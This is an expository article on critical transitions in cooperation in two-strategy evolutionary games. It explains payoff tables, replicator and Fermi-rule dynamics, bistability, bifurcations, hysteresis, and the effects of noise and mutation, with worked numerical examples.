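# Critical transitions in cooperation in two-strategy games: how payoffs, noise and initial conditions decide the outcome

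## What are two-strategy games, well-mixed populations and critical transitions?

A two-strategy game is a mathematical model of an encounter between two people, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Each person's payoff, meaning what they get from the encounter, depends on both choices. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, trace game theory to 1920s papers by the mathematician John von Neumann, which assumed fully rational players. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price applied the theory to biology and dropped that assumption. They founded evolutionary game theory, the study of which behaviours spread through a population over time. A behaviour may spread because successful types leave more offspring or because people copy neighbours who are doing well, and much of the mathematics is the same in both cases.

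The variable x is the fraction of the population that cooperates. Slightly better rewards for cooperating often raise x slightly. In some games, though, a tiny change in the rewards takes a population from nearly universal cooperation to almost none, and restoring the old rewards does not bring cooperation back. The same pattern is well known in research on ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, describes tipping points at which a system shifts suddenly to a contrasting regime. In cooperation, a critical transition is a large change in the long-run value of x that follows from a small change in a parameter, such as a payoff.

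### The payoff table and its four games

Four payoffs describe the encounter. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives the "sucker's" payoff S and the defector receives T, the temptation to defect.

| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R | S |
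| You defect | T | P |

If the other person cooperates, you do better by cooperating too when R - T is positive. If the other person defects, you do better by cooperating when S - P is positive. Each difference can be positive or negative, which gives four games.

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, illustrates three two-strategy games with two men in a rowboat. In the easiest case they sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each man would row alone if he had to, and if the other rows, he prefers to row too and get home sooner. Skyrms calls this Prisoner's Delight; the usual name is the harmony game. In the second case the men sit side by side with one oar each. A man rowing alone sends the boat in circles, so rowing is worthwhile only if the other rows. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of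 hunters who can bring down a deer together but can each catch a hare alone. In the third case each man has two oars again, but there is no dinner and both are very tired. They would rather both row home than camp on the shore, but each prefers to rest whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two suspects who each gain by confessing, although both would be better off if both kept quiet.

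In the snowdrift game, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) describe it in *Evolutionary game theory*, a snowdrift blocks a road and traps one person on each side. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but if the other refuses, digging is better than staying stuck. The game is also called hawk-dove or chicken.

| Game | R - T | S - P | Example (R, S, T, P) | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | positive | positive | 3, 1, 2, 0 | always cooperate |
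| Stag hunt | positive | negative | 3, 1, 2, 2 | do as the other does |
| Snowdrift | negative | positive | 3, 1, 5, 0 | do the opposite |
| Prisoner's dilemma | negative | negative | 3, 1, 4, 2 | always defect |

Papers differ on what counts as a prisoner's dilemma. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2009) requires the full ordering T > R > P > S. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for any game in which defecting always pays better. The looser definition is enough to predict which way a population moves, because that depends only on the signs of T − R and P − S. The stricter definition also requires R > P, which means that a population of defectors is worse off than a population of cooperators.

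### Random meetings and the payoff advantage

A game for two becomes a model of a society once there is a rule for who meets whom. The simplest is the well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 - x, and so does a defector. The difference between their expected payoffs is the payoff advantage of cooperation:

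D(x) = (R - T)x + (S - P)(1 - x)

This difference is a straight line in x, running from S - P when nobody cooperates to R - T when everybody does. It is always positive in a harmony game and always negative in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt it rises from negative to positive, so cooperators earn more than defectors only when enough people already cooperate. In a snowdrift game it falls from positive to negative, so cooperators earn more only when few enough people cooperate.

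Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, supposes that a hare is worth 3 whatever anyone else does, a shared stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. If x is the fraction of stag hunters, the advantage of hunting stag is D(x) = 4x - 3, so hunting stag is better only if more than three quarters of the population do it. "Everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are both self-sustaining, though the first is better for all.

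Well-mixed models make the strong assumption that players meet at random. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) studies the same four games on a square grid, where each player interacts only with four neighbours. Cooperation can then survive where it would collapse in a well-mixed population, and some payoffs produce chaotic patterns that never settle. Results for well-mixed populations therefore need to be recalculated before they are applied to players who interact only with their neighbours.

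One game will serve as a running example. Its payoffs are R = 1, T = 0.5, S = -0.5 and P = 0, and every cooperator also receives a bonus h, whoever the partner is. The bonus raises R and S by the same amount, so

D(x) = x - 1/2 + h

At h = 0, R - T = 0.5 and S - P = -0.5. The game is a stag hunt because the first difference is positive and the second is negative. It also meets the stricter ordering for a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. Cooperation has a higher payoff than defection when more than half the population cooperates. If h rises above 0.5, both differences are positive and the game becomes a harmony game. If h falls below -0.5, which amounts to a fine on cooperators, both are negative and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

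### Update rules, and how to read a plot of dx/dt

D(x) shows who is earning more at a given moment. To know what happens next one also needs an update rule, the way a player decides whether to keep or change strategy. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, pictures each player with an alarm clock that rings at random times; when it rings, the player may switch. The rules fall into three families:

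- Copying others: the player looks at somebody else, compares payoffs and may take over that person's strategy.
- Choosing by expected payoff: the player works out what each strategy would earn against the present population and usually picks the better one.
- Judging by aspiration: the player compares their own payoff with a level they hope for and tends to switch after falling short, without looking at anyone else.

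Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, study the aspiration family, where D(x) alone does not determine how players behave. Adding 10 to all four payoffs leaves D(x) unchanged, but players who were dissatisfied may now be content to keep their strategies.

Whatever the rule, the change in x is an inflow minus an outflow. If defectors become cooperators at rate u(x) and cooperators become defectors at rate v(x), then in a very large population

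dx/dt = (1 - x)u(x) - x v(x)

This is the mean-field equation, and its solutions are the mean-field prediction. For example, if each player compares payoffs with a random other player and, when the other earns more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference, the equation becomes the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1 - x)D(x). The factor x(1 - x) appears because copying changes x only when a cooperator and a defector meet.

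A plot of dx/dt against x shows how cooperation will change from any starting point. Cooperation grows where the curve lies above the horizontal axis and shrinks where it lies below. Points where the curve touches or crosses the axis are steady states, where the equation predicts no further change. For the running example at h = 0, under this copying rule, the curve starts at zero, dips below the axis, crosses it at x = 1/2, and stays above it until it returns to zero at x = 1. Cooperation therefore declines at x = 0.4, where dx/dt = -0.024, and rises at x = 0.6, where dx/dt = +0.024.

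A steady state is stable if small disturbances die out. On the plot, this happens where the curve slopes downward through the axis, because a population slightly to the left moves right and one slightly to the right moves left. Where the curve slopes upward through the axis, the population moves away from the steady state. Here x = 0 and x = 1 are stable and x = 1/2 is unstable. A population with two stable steady states is bistable, and the starting values that lead to each one form its basin of attraction. A population that starts at x0 = 0.49 ends in universal defection, while one that starts at 0.51 ends in universal cooperation.

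### Four things that go by the name of noise

People do not follow payoffs perfectly. The literature uses "noise" for at least four different departures from the equation above, which are worth distinguishing because they have different effects.

Noise most often means errors in choice. A standard formula gives the probability of choosing cooperation as 1/(1 + exp(-D/θ)), where D is the payoff advantage of cooperating and θ is the noise. If D is 0.1, the player almost always cooperates when θ = 0.01, but cooperates about 73 per cent of the time when θ = 0.1 and about 52 per cent when θ = 1. Copying rules use the same formula, with D replaced by the payoff gap between the player and the person observed, so players sometimes copy somebody who is doing worse. Notation varies between papers. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues call θ an effective temperature, Sandholm writes η, and Traulsen and Hauert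 use an "intensity of selection" that works as the inverse, so a large value means little noise.

Mutation means that, with probability μ, a revising player ignores payoffs and picks a strategy at random. It matters most when players copy each other, because a strategy that has died out can no longer be copied, but mutation can bring it back.

Payoffs can fluctuate with the environment even when players make no mistakes. In the model of Wang and colleagues, one random draw per generation shifts everyone's payoffs, as a bad harvest would, so a larger population does not average the shock away. Replacing fluctuating payoffs with their mean can also be misleading. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) shows that a prisoner's dilemma with fluctuating payoffs can behave like a hawk-dove game with constant ones. Wang and colleagues likewise find lasting mixtures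 of cooperators and defectors in a prisoner's dilemma, although a shock that moves all four payoffs equally has no effect.

Chance enters a finite population through who happens to revise their strategy and whom they observe. Its effect shrinks as the population grows, and Sandholm notes that the mean-field equation is a very good approximation for large populations over limited periods. Over unlimited time, however, a finite population of copiers without mutation must end up all cooperating or all defecting, even where the equation predicts a permanent mixture. Traulsen and Hauert report that in such cases the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size. A state that the population eventually leaves, but only after a very long time, is called metastable.

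### Folds, crossings and hysteresis

The remaining terms describe how steady states move when a parameter changes, and one diagram can illustrate them. It plots every steady state of the running example under the copying rule, with the bonus h on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis. Solid lines mark stable states and dashed lines mark unstable ones. The line x = 0 is solid up to h = 0.5 and dashed beyond, while x = 1 is dashed up to h = -0.5 and solid beyond. A dashed diagonal, x = 1/2 - h, joins the two points where these lines switch between solid and dashed. The solid lines and the diagonal together form an angular S.

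For h between -0.5 and 0.5 the population is bistable, and the diagonal is the border between the two basins of attraction. At h = 0.3, for example, any start above x0 = 0.2 leads to full cooperation. The border falls as h increases, and at h = 0.5 the diagonal crosses the line x = 0 and the two exchange stability, which is a transcritical bifurcation. (The diagonal continues below x = 0 as a solution of the equation, but a negative fraction of cooperators is impossible.) When h is above 0.5, even a few cooperators are enough to take over the whole population.

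If a small share of revising players choose at random, the corners of the S become round, and the lower solid line bends smoothly back into the dashed one. This bend is a fold, or saddle-node, where a stable and an unstable steady state meet and vanish. Once h passes the fold, no steady state remains near the bottom, so the population climbs to the upper branch. The term "fold" comes from catastrophe theory, the mathematician René Thom's classification of such sudden changes. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2019) sets out his scheme, in which a fold needs only one changing parameter. With two changing parameters, a pair of folds can merge at a point called a cusp, beyond which the S has straightened out and there is no jump.

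The S-shaped curve also explains why undoing a change may not undo its effect. If h rises slowly from the lower left, cooperation stays near zero until the right-hand fold, then jumps up. If h then falls, cooperation stays near full, even below the value of h at which it jumped, until it drops at the left-hand fold. This difference between the upward and downward paths is called hysteresis. Between the folds, predicting how many people cooperate requires knowing the population's history as well as the payoffs.

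Physicists call a jump a first-order or discontinuous transition, and a gradual onset a second-order or continuous one. Helbing and Lozano find both when they alter the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If S - P rises through zero while R - T stays negative, the game becomes a snowdrift game and the share of cooperators grows smoothly from zero. This is a transcritical bifurcation at x = 0, like the corner of the S-shaped curve at h = 0.5. But the snowdrift game has a stable mixture just above zero where the population can settle, whereas the running example has no stable state short of full cooperation.

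## When does a small change in payoffs switch the outcome?

A change in payoffs can switch the outcome by making a steady state unstable or by moving the border between two basins of attraction past the population's starting point. Both effects appear in the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1 - x)D(x), the standard mean-field equation for these games.

### The replicator equation and its steady states

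Suppose that cooperators and defectors each multiply at a rate equal to their expected payoff. The ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 - x), then grows at a rate equal to the payoff advantage D(x). By calculus, this growth rate also equals (dx/dt)/[x(1 - x)], which gives the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1 - x)D(x). Only payoff differences matter, because any growth that both types share cancels out. Players who copy better-earning others with a probability proportional to the payoff gap follow the same equation.

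Taylor and Jonker proposed the replicator equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983, according to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026). The name comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's term "replicators". Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the equation: an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and a rate of change proportional to the payoff difference.

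Steady states occur where one of the three factors is zero. Two of them, x = 0 and x = 1, exist whatever the payoffs, because a population with only one type has nobody different to copy. The third is the point where D(x) = 0:

x* = (P - S)/(R - S - T + P)

This lies between 0 and 1 only if P - S and R - T have the same sign, which makes the game a stag hunt (both positive) or a snowdrift game (both negative).

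A steady state can gain or lose stability only when the payoffs pass through T = R or S = P. A rare cooperator among defectors earns S while the defectors earn P, so cooperators initially grow at the rate S - P, and full defection is stable when S < P. A rare defector among cooperators earns T while the cooperators earn R, so defectors initially grow at the rate T - R, and full cooperation is stable when T < R. A small disturbance from the mixed steady state x* grows at the rate (1 - x*)(P - S), so x* is unstable in a stag hunt, where P > S, and stable in a snowdrift game, where P < S.

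### The map of outcomes

Adding a constant to all four payoffs changes nothing in this equation, and multiplying them all by a positive number changes only the speed. So if R exceeds P, we can set R = 1 and P = 0 and plot any game as a point on a plane. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) do this in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, with T from 0 to 2 on the horizontal axis and S from -1 to 1 on the vertical axis. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 divide this map into four squares: harmony at upper left, snowdrift at upper right, stag hunt at lower left and prisoner's dilemma at lower right.

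Crossing a line has different effects in different places:

| Border crossed | What happens to cooperation |
|---|---|
| Harmony to snowdrift (T rises past 1, S positive) | falls gradually from 1 |
| Snowdrift to prisoner's dilemma (S falls past 0, T above 1) | has already shrunk to 0 at the border |
| Stag hunt to prisoner's dilemma (T rises past 1, S negative) | jumps from 1 to 0, if the population was cooperating |
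| Stag hunt to harmony (S rises past 0, T below 1) | jumps from 0 to 1, if the population was defecting |

The jumps happen only if a few individuals of the other type are present. A population with no cooperators stays at x = 0 even after that state has become unstable.

The outcome can change smoothly but still steeply. In a snowdrift game, the stable share of cooperators is S/(S + T - 1), so with S = 0.01, raising T from 1.002 to 1.05 cuts the share from 83 to 17 per cent. Near the centre of the map, where both payoff differences are small, data from a smooth transition could easily be mistaken for a jump.

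The bistable share of the map depends on which payoffs one considers likely. If all four payoffs are drawn at random from the same distribution, half of all games have a dominant strategy, one that does better whatever the other player does. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) reports that a quarter have a stable mixture. The remaining quarter have two stable states.

### Routes out of the prisoner's dilemma

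Helbing and Lozano ask how taxes, rewards or social mechanisms could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with more cooperation. They describe different routes for changing the payoffs, and the route matters as much as the final payoffs.

- **Prisoner's dilemma to harmony.** S - P and R - T turn positive together. Full defection loses stability just as full cooperation gains it, and the population jumps from one to the other.
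- **Prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt.** Only R - T turns positive. Full cooperation becomes stable, but so far as the equation goes a population of defectors stays where it is. It moves only if a random disturbance lifts the share of cooperators above x*.
- **Prisoner's dilemma to snowdrift.** Only S - P turns positive, and cooperation rises smoothly from zero.

Longer routes combine these. For example, one goes through snowdrift into harmony and then to stag hunt. A population that takes this route ends with everyone cooperating, although everyone defecting would also be stable in stag hunt. Helbing and Lozano suggest that changing taxes over time could steer a population along it.

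They also place known explanations of cooperation on the map, using payoffs from the biologist Martin Nowak. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, so R = b - c, S = -c, T = b and P = 0. Under kin selection, where players are related to degree r, R - T and S - P both become br - c. Both change sign at r = c/b, so kin selection takes the direct route to harmony. With b = 3 and c = 1, the outcome switches from everyone defecting to everyone cooperating as r rises past one third.

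Under direct reciprocity, players meet repeatedly, with probability w of another round. Cooperators who withdraw help from defectors earn (b - c)/(1 - w) from each other. With the same b and c, the game becomes a stag hunt once w exceeds one third. The threshold x* falls from 1/2 at w = 0.5 to about 0.06 at w = 0.9, which makes it easier to start cooperation. Defection remains stable because S - P stays at -c.

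Costly punishment also leads to a stag hunt. Suppose each cooperator pays γ to impose a fine β on every defector they meet. Full cooperation is then stable if β exceeds c, but a lone cooperator does worse than it would without punishment, because it has to punish everyone it meets. The threshold is (c + γ)/(β + γ), or one half when c = 1, γ = 1 and β = 3.

Helbing and Lozano sort transitions into three types. In equilibrium displacement, the states x = 0 and x = 1 move, as they do when mutation is strong. In equilibrium selection, they stay in place but their stability changes, which happens on all the routes above. In equilibrium creation, a new steady state appears. The types overlap. For example, the route to the snowdrift game makes full defection unstable and also creates a stable mixture. In Helbing and Lozano's example of creation alone, group pressure that fades as cooperation spreads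 adds new steady states without changing the stability of x = 0 and x = 1.

### When the payoff advantage is constant

In Nowak's payoffs without relatedness, R - T and S - P both equal -c. A cooperator gives up c whoever the partner is, so D(x) = -c for every x. The size of b doesn't affect the direction of change, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive it. These payoffs define the donation game, which *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes as the benchmark for testing evolutionary dynamics of cooperation.

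The same happens whenever R + P = S + T. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) shows that if each player's act adds a fixed amount to their own payoff and a fixed amount to their partner's, the game must be either a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game. On the map, these additive games lie on the diagonal S + T = 1, which runs from harmony to the prisoner's dilemma through the central point where the four squares meet. Stag hunts and snowdrift games can arise only if the value of an act depends on what the other player does.

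When D is constant, the formula for x* has a zero denominator and there is no interior steady state. If every cooperator in the donation game receives a bonus h, then D = h - c, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes by a factor of exp((h - c)t) after time t. With c = 1, cooperation rises from 1 to 99 per cent in about 92 units of time at h = 1.1, and falls from 99 to 1 per cent in the same time at h = 0.9. The outcome switches at h = 1 from every mixed starting point.

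At h = 1, cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff, so every value of x is a steady state and disturbances neither grow nor die out. Traulsen and Hauert call this the neutral case. It matters little in infinite populations because it requires the payoffs to match exactly, but it is the reference point for studying chance in finite populations.

### A state loses stability, or the border passes the start

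In the running example, the payoff advantage varies with x. Full defection and full cooperation are both stable for h between -0.5 and 0.5, and the border between their basins is x* = 1/2 - h.

| Bonus h | Border x* | Full defection | Full cooperation | A start at x0 = 0.4 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.6 | none | stable | unstable | full defection |
| 0 | 0.50 | stable | stable | full defection |
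| 0.09 | 0.41 | stable | stable | full defection |
| 0.11 | 0.39 | stable | stable | full cooperation |
| 0.6 | none | unstable | stable | full cooperation |

For x0 = 0.4, the outcome switches at h = 0.1 because the border moves past this starting point. No steady state changes stability at that value of h.

If a researcher runs a fresh population for each value of h, always starting from x0 = 0.4, a graph of final cooperation against h shows a step at h = 0.1. If the researcher instead takes a single population of defectors, with an occasional stray cooperator, and raises h very slowly, the step appears at h = 0.5, where full defection loses stability. The two steps look alike, but only the first depends on the researcher's choice of starting point. It moves to h = -0.1 for x0 = 0.6 and to h = 0.3 for x0 = 0.2.

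The same contrast is visible on the map of S and T. Its lines T = 1 and S = 0 are fixed. Inside the stag hunt square there is a further line, on which x* equals the starting share:

S = (T - 1) x0/(1 - x0)

In the stag hunt, the boundary between cooperation and defection always passes through the centre of the map, and its slope depends on x0, the initial share of cooperators. When x0 is close to 0, the boundary lies almost along S = 0, so nearly the whole stag hunt square ends in defection. As x0 approaches 1, the boundary moves towards T = 1. For x0 of one third, one half and two thirds, the population ends in cooperation in a quarter, a half and three quarters of the square, respectively. Roca and colleagues' 2008 simulations started from different shares of cooperators, and the starting share affected the results only in the stag hunt. A published phase diagram of the stag hunt therefore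 means little unless x0 is given.

If half the population starts as cooperators, the line is T = S + 1. Cooperation also becomes risk dominant at this line, meaning that it has the larger basin of attraction. In the running example, this happens at h = 0. Simulations often start with equal shares of the two strategies by default, so a jump in the outcome at the point of risk dominance may reflect only that choice.

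The border's position also depends on whom people meet. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth a, the border in a well-mixed population is x* = a. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) covers players who each meet only k others. If the 2018 model always includes the person a player compares payoffs with among those k, the basin of cooperation vanishes when k(1 - a) is 1 or less. For example, when k = 1, a stag hunter who compares payoffs with a hare hunter has no other partner, so the stag hunter always earns less.

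*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) analyses players on a ring, each with two neighbours, with cooperators initially scattered at random. It proves that, whatever the initial proportion of cooperators, a large ring almost certainly ends in full cooperation when T is below S + 1 and in full defection when T is above it. When T is below S + 1, a run of four adjacent cooperators can never die out, and a large ring almost certainly contains one.

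Research on tipping points in other fields distinguishes slow from fast parameter changes. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) proves that when a parameter changes slowly enough, a system leaves its stable state only if that state meets a bifurcation along the way. For faster changes, *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) introduces the term "basin instability" for cases in which a stable state moves so quickly that the system lags behind and can end up in another basin, a possibility that standard bifurcation diagrams don't show.

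A small change in payoffs cannot move a stag hunt population that has settled at x = 0 or x = 1, because both are fixed points of the replicator equation, but it can switch the outcome for a population that is still changing. In the running example, the population starts at x0 = 0.4 with a bonus of h = 0.2, which puts the border at 0.3, so cooperation rises. Cutting the bonus to 0.05 moves the border to 0.45. If the cut comes within the first 1.7 units of time, the population is still below the new border and cooperation collapses. A later cut only slows the rise.

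The two kinds of jump also differ in how long the population takes to settle. In the running example, a population starting from x0 = 0.4 takes about 17 units of time to reach 90 per cent cooperation at h = 0.11 and about 27 at h = 0.101, which is ten times closer to the switch. The delay grows much faster near h = 0.5. A population starting with 0.1 per cent cooperators takes about 49 units at h = 0.6 and about 245 at h = 0.51. A simulation that stops too early will therefore overestimate the value of h at which this jump occurs.

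### Why the replicator equation has no folds here

In a fold, two steady states meet and vanish. With two players and fixed payoffs, D(x) is a straight line, so unless it is flat, it crosses zero at most once and there is at most one steady state between 0 and 1. The states at 0 and 1 cannot vanish, so no fold can occur. x* can enter or leave the range of possible values only through 0 or 1, where it exchanges stability with the state already there in a transcritical bifurcation.

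Gokhale and Traulsen's *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010) reports that two-player games have at most one isolated interior steady state, however many strategies there are. Games with more players can have more. The paper shows that with two strategies and three players, the payoff difference D(x) is quadratic and can cross zero twice, and that with d players there can be up to d - 1 interior steady states.

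A curved D(x) can produce a fold, but doesn't always. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) studies a game whose payoffs depend on the state of the environment. As T varies, steady states cross at T = R and T = R + S - P, but there are no folds. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) does find a fold, in a prisoner's dilemma with a constant cost of cooperating, c. The model adds a curved term that favours whichever strategy is rarer. For one strength of that term, two mixed steady states appear together when c falls below 0.376.

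Even when D(x) is linear, mutation also adds a term to the equation that is not zero at x = 0 or x = 1, so neither end remains a steady state. In a stag hunt, where both ends are stable without mutation, a little mutation moves each stable state slightly inward, so one contains a few cooperators and the other a few defectors. These two states and the unstable one between them can then all shift as the payoffs change, and two of the three can meet.

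## What does noise do when players copy one another?

When players revise their strategies only by copying, errors in copying change how fast a large population moves but not where it ends up. This holds when players never pick a strategy at random, they compare average payoffs, and the payoffs stay constant. If any of these conditions fails, noise can shift, create or remove a jump in cooperation.

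### The Fermi rule, and why its noise cancels

The Fermi rule applies the standard formula for errors to copying. A player who looks at somebody earning g more (or less, if g is negative) adopts that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(-g/θ)). Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the formula from statistical mechanics and called the process pairwise comparison. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, derive the same rule from a biased coin that picks each of the two strategies with probability proportional to its "fitness", exp(payoff/θ).

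For x to rise, a defector must revise and happen to look at a cooperator, which has probability (1 - x)x. The defector then switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(-D/θ)). For x to fall, a cooperator must revise and look at a defector, which is equally likely, and then switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(D/θ)). Subtracting the second flow from the first gives the mean-field equation:

dx/dt = x(1 - x) tanh(D(x)/2θ)

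The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always has the same sign as its argument, so cooperation grows where D is positive and shrinks where D is negative, at every positive θ. The steady states, their stability and their basins of attraction are therefore the same as for the replicator equation. In the running example, the outcome for a population that starts at x0 = 0.4 still switches at h = 0.1, and full defection still loses stability at h = 0.5.

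The speed does depend on θ. At h = 0 and x = 0.4, dx/dt is -0.24 for θ = 0.01, -0.11 for θ = 0.1 and -0.012 for θ = 1. When noise is low, players copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference. When noise is high, the equation becomes the replicator equation slowed down by a factor of 2θ. At h = 0.11, a population starting from x0 = 0.4 takes about 340 units of time to reach 90 per cent cooperation when θ = 10, compared with 17 under the replicator equation. A simulation that stops at a fixed time can show an effect of noise that would disappear in a longer run.

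The cancellation does not depend on the exact formula. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) considers any rule in which the probability of copying rises with the payoff gap. The net flow is then the probability of copying someone who is ahead by D minus the probability of copying someone who is behind by D, which has the same sign as D. This holds even if players are reluctant to switch and usually ignore somebody who earns the same as they do. In a finite population, however, chance adds a random term that shrinks as 1/√N, and θ then affects which strategy eventually takes over.

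### Mutation makes noise matter

Suppose that a revising player copies with probability 1 - μ and otherwise picks one of the two strategies at random. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* uses this kind of revision step for a larger set of strategies. Random picks turn defectors into cooperators at rate μ(1 - x)/2 and cooperators into defectors at rate μx/2, which adds a net flow of μ(1/2 - x):

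dx/dt = (1 - μ)x(1 - x) tanh(D(x)/2θ) + μ(1/2 - x)

Mutation pulls the population towards an even mixture with a strength that does not depend on the noise level θ. The pull of payoffs weakens as θ grows, so mutation has relatively more influence when noise is high.

In the running example at h = 0, let y = x - 1/2, so that D = y. The even mixture, y = 0, is always a steady state. Close to it, copying pushes the population away at rate (1 - μ)/(8θ) and mutation pulls it back at rate μ. The mixture is stable once

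μ/(1 - μ) > 1/(8θ)

Any other steady state must satisfy

μ/(1 - μ) = (1/4 - y²) tanh(y/2θ)/y

The right-hand side approaches its largest value, 1/(8θ), as y approaches 0, and falls steadily to zero at y = 1/2 and y = -1/2. So there are exactly two further states below the threshold, one with mostly cooperators and one with mostly defectors, and none above it.

The two states approach the even mixture smoothly and merge with it at the threshold, so the change is continuous. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation. With θ = 1, the threshold is μ = 1/9:

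| Mutation μ | Lower stable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| above 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The threshold is equivalent to μ = 1/(1 + 8θ), which is 56 per cent at θ = 0.1 and 1.2 per cent at θ = 10. Noise did not affect where the population ended up without mutation, but it does determine how much mutation a cooperating or defecting majority can withstand.

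The smooth merger depends on the symmetry of the game at h = 0. With a bonus of h = 0.05 and θ = 1, the lower stable state and the unstable state meet in a fold at a mutation rate μ of about 7.3 per cent. Raising μ from 7 to 8 per cent increases cooperation in a mostly defecting population from about 25 to about 81 per cent.

Noise also changes the range of bonuses for which the population is bistable. Solving the steady-state condition for h gives

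h = 2θ artanh[μy/((1 - μ)(1/4 - y²))] - y

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The folds are the points where this curve turns back. Without mutation, the range is -0.5 to 0.5 whatever the noise. With μ = 0.05, it runs from -0.36 to 0.36 at θ = 0.1 and from -0.11 to 0.11 at θ = 1. It closes completely at θ = 2.375.

The meaning of "mutation rate" varies between papers. Hauert and McAvoy define μ as the probability of switching to the opposite strategy. This doubles the mutation term, to μ(1 - 2x), and halves the threshold to 1/(16θ).

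With more than two strategies, mutation can cause a jump by itself. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) studies a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the partner's previous move. At low mutation rates, a state close to universal defection is stable. As mutation increases, this state meets an unstable one and both vanish, leaving a mixture of the three strategies as the only stable state. In the paper's main example, this happens when the chance of mutating into each of the other two strategies is about 0.5 per cent. That figure applies to a rule comparing a player's fitness with the population average, but the Fermi rule gives the same sequence of changes at different mutation rates.

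### When players compare payoffs from a few encounters

The cancellation of θ also assumes that players compare average payoffs. People more often see what someone earned on one occasion. Suppose in the running example that the revising player and the person they observe each meet one random partner, and the revising player compares the two payoffs. Luck now affects the comparison, and the equation contains the average of tanh over the possible payoff gaps. This average can differ in sign from the tanh of the average gap.

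With almost no noise, players respond only to which of the two payoffs is larger. For any h between -0.5 and 0.5, a cooperator earns more than any defector after meeting a cooperator, and less after meeting a defector. A cooperator therefore earns more than a defector with probability x, so cooperation spreads only if x exceeds 1/2, whatever the bonus. With a lot of noise, players also respond to the size of the difference, and the border returns to its usual place at 1/2 - h.

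At h = 0.2, the border moves from 0.5 to 0.3 as θ increases. A population starting at x0 = 0.4 ends in full defection if θ is below about 0.33 and in full cooperation if θ is above it. Traulsen and colleagues suggested that random variation in payoffs might be equivalent to a higher temperature. That holds when the variation is symmetrical, but here it is not.

Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Effects of group size and noise on cooperation in population evolution*, study a related case with larger groups. Their players take part in a public goods game, in which each cooperator pays 1 into a pot, the pot grows by a factor r, and everyone in the group receives an equal share. In each step, a group of random size forms from a population of 100,000, plays once and dissolves. One random member of the population then dies. The replacement is a cooperator with probability

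1/(1 + exp((P_D - P_C)/K))

where P_C and P_D are the total payoffs of the group's cooperators and defectors, and K is the noise.

When groups have one to three members, more noise raises cooperation for r below 3 and lowers it for r above 3. The simulations, which started with half the population cooperating, closely match the mean-field equation. In the limit of no noise, that equation gives a jump from about 40 per cent cooperation just below r = 3 to full cooperation just above it. The jump occurs there because two cooperators in a group of three earn more in total than the one defector only if r exceeds 3. Noise makes the rise gradual, and when noise is very strong, every replacement is a coin toss and cooperation tends to 50 per cent.

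Groups of one to five members can produce bistability. At r = 3.5 and K = 0.1, Zhang and Tang's simulations end either in full cooperation or in a mixture, depending on the starting share of cooperators. In their equation, the mixture has about 35 per cent cooperation, and full cooperation requires a starting share above about 80 per cent.

They also find hysteresis at K = 1. They raised r in steps from 1.1, then lowered it in steps from 9, starting each run from the final state of the previous one. Over a range of r, the two sweeps reached different states. Noise also shifts the value of r above which a cooperating population can resist a single defector. This threshold is about 2.75 at K = 0.1, and the same calculation gives about 2.88 at K = 0.05.

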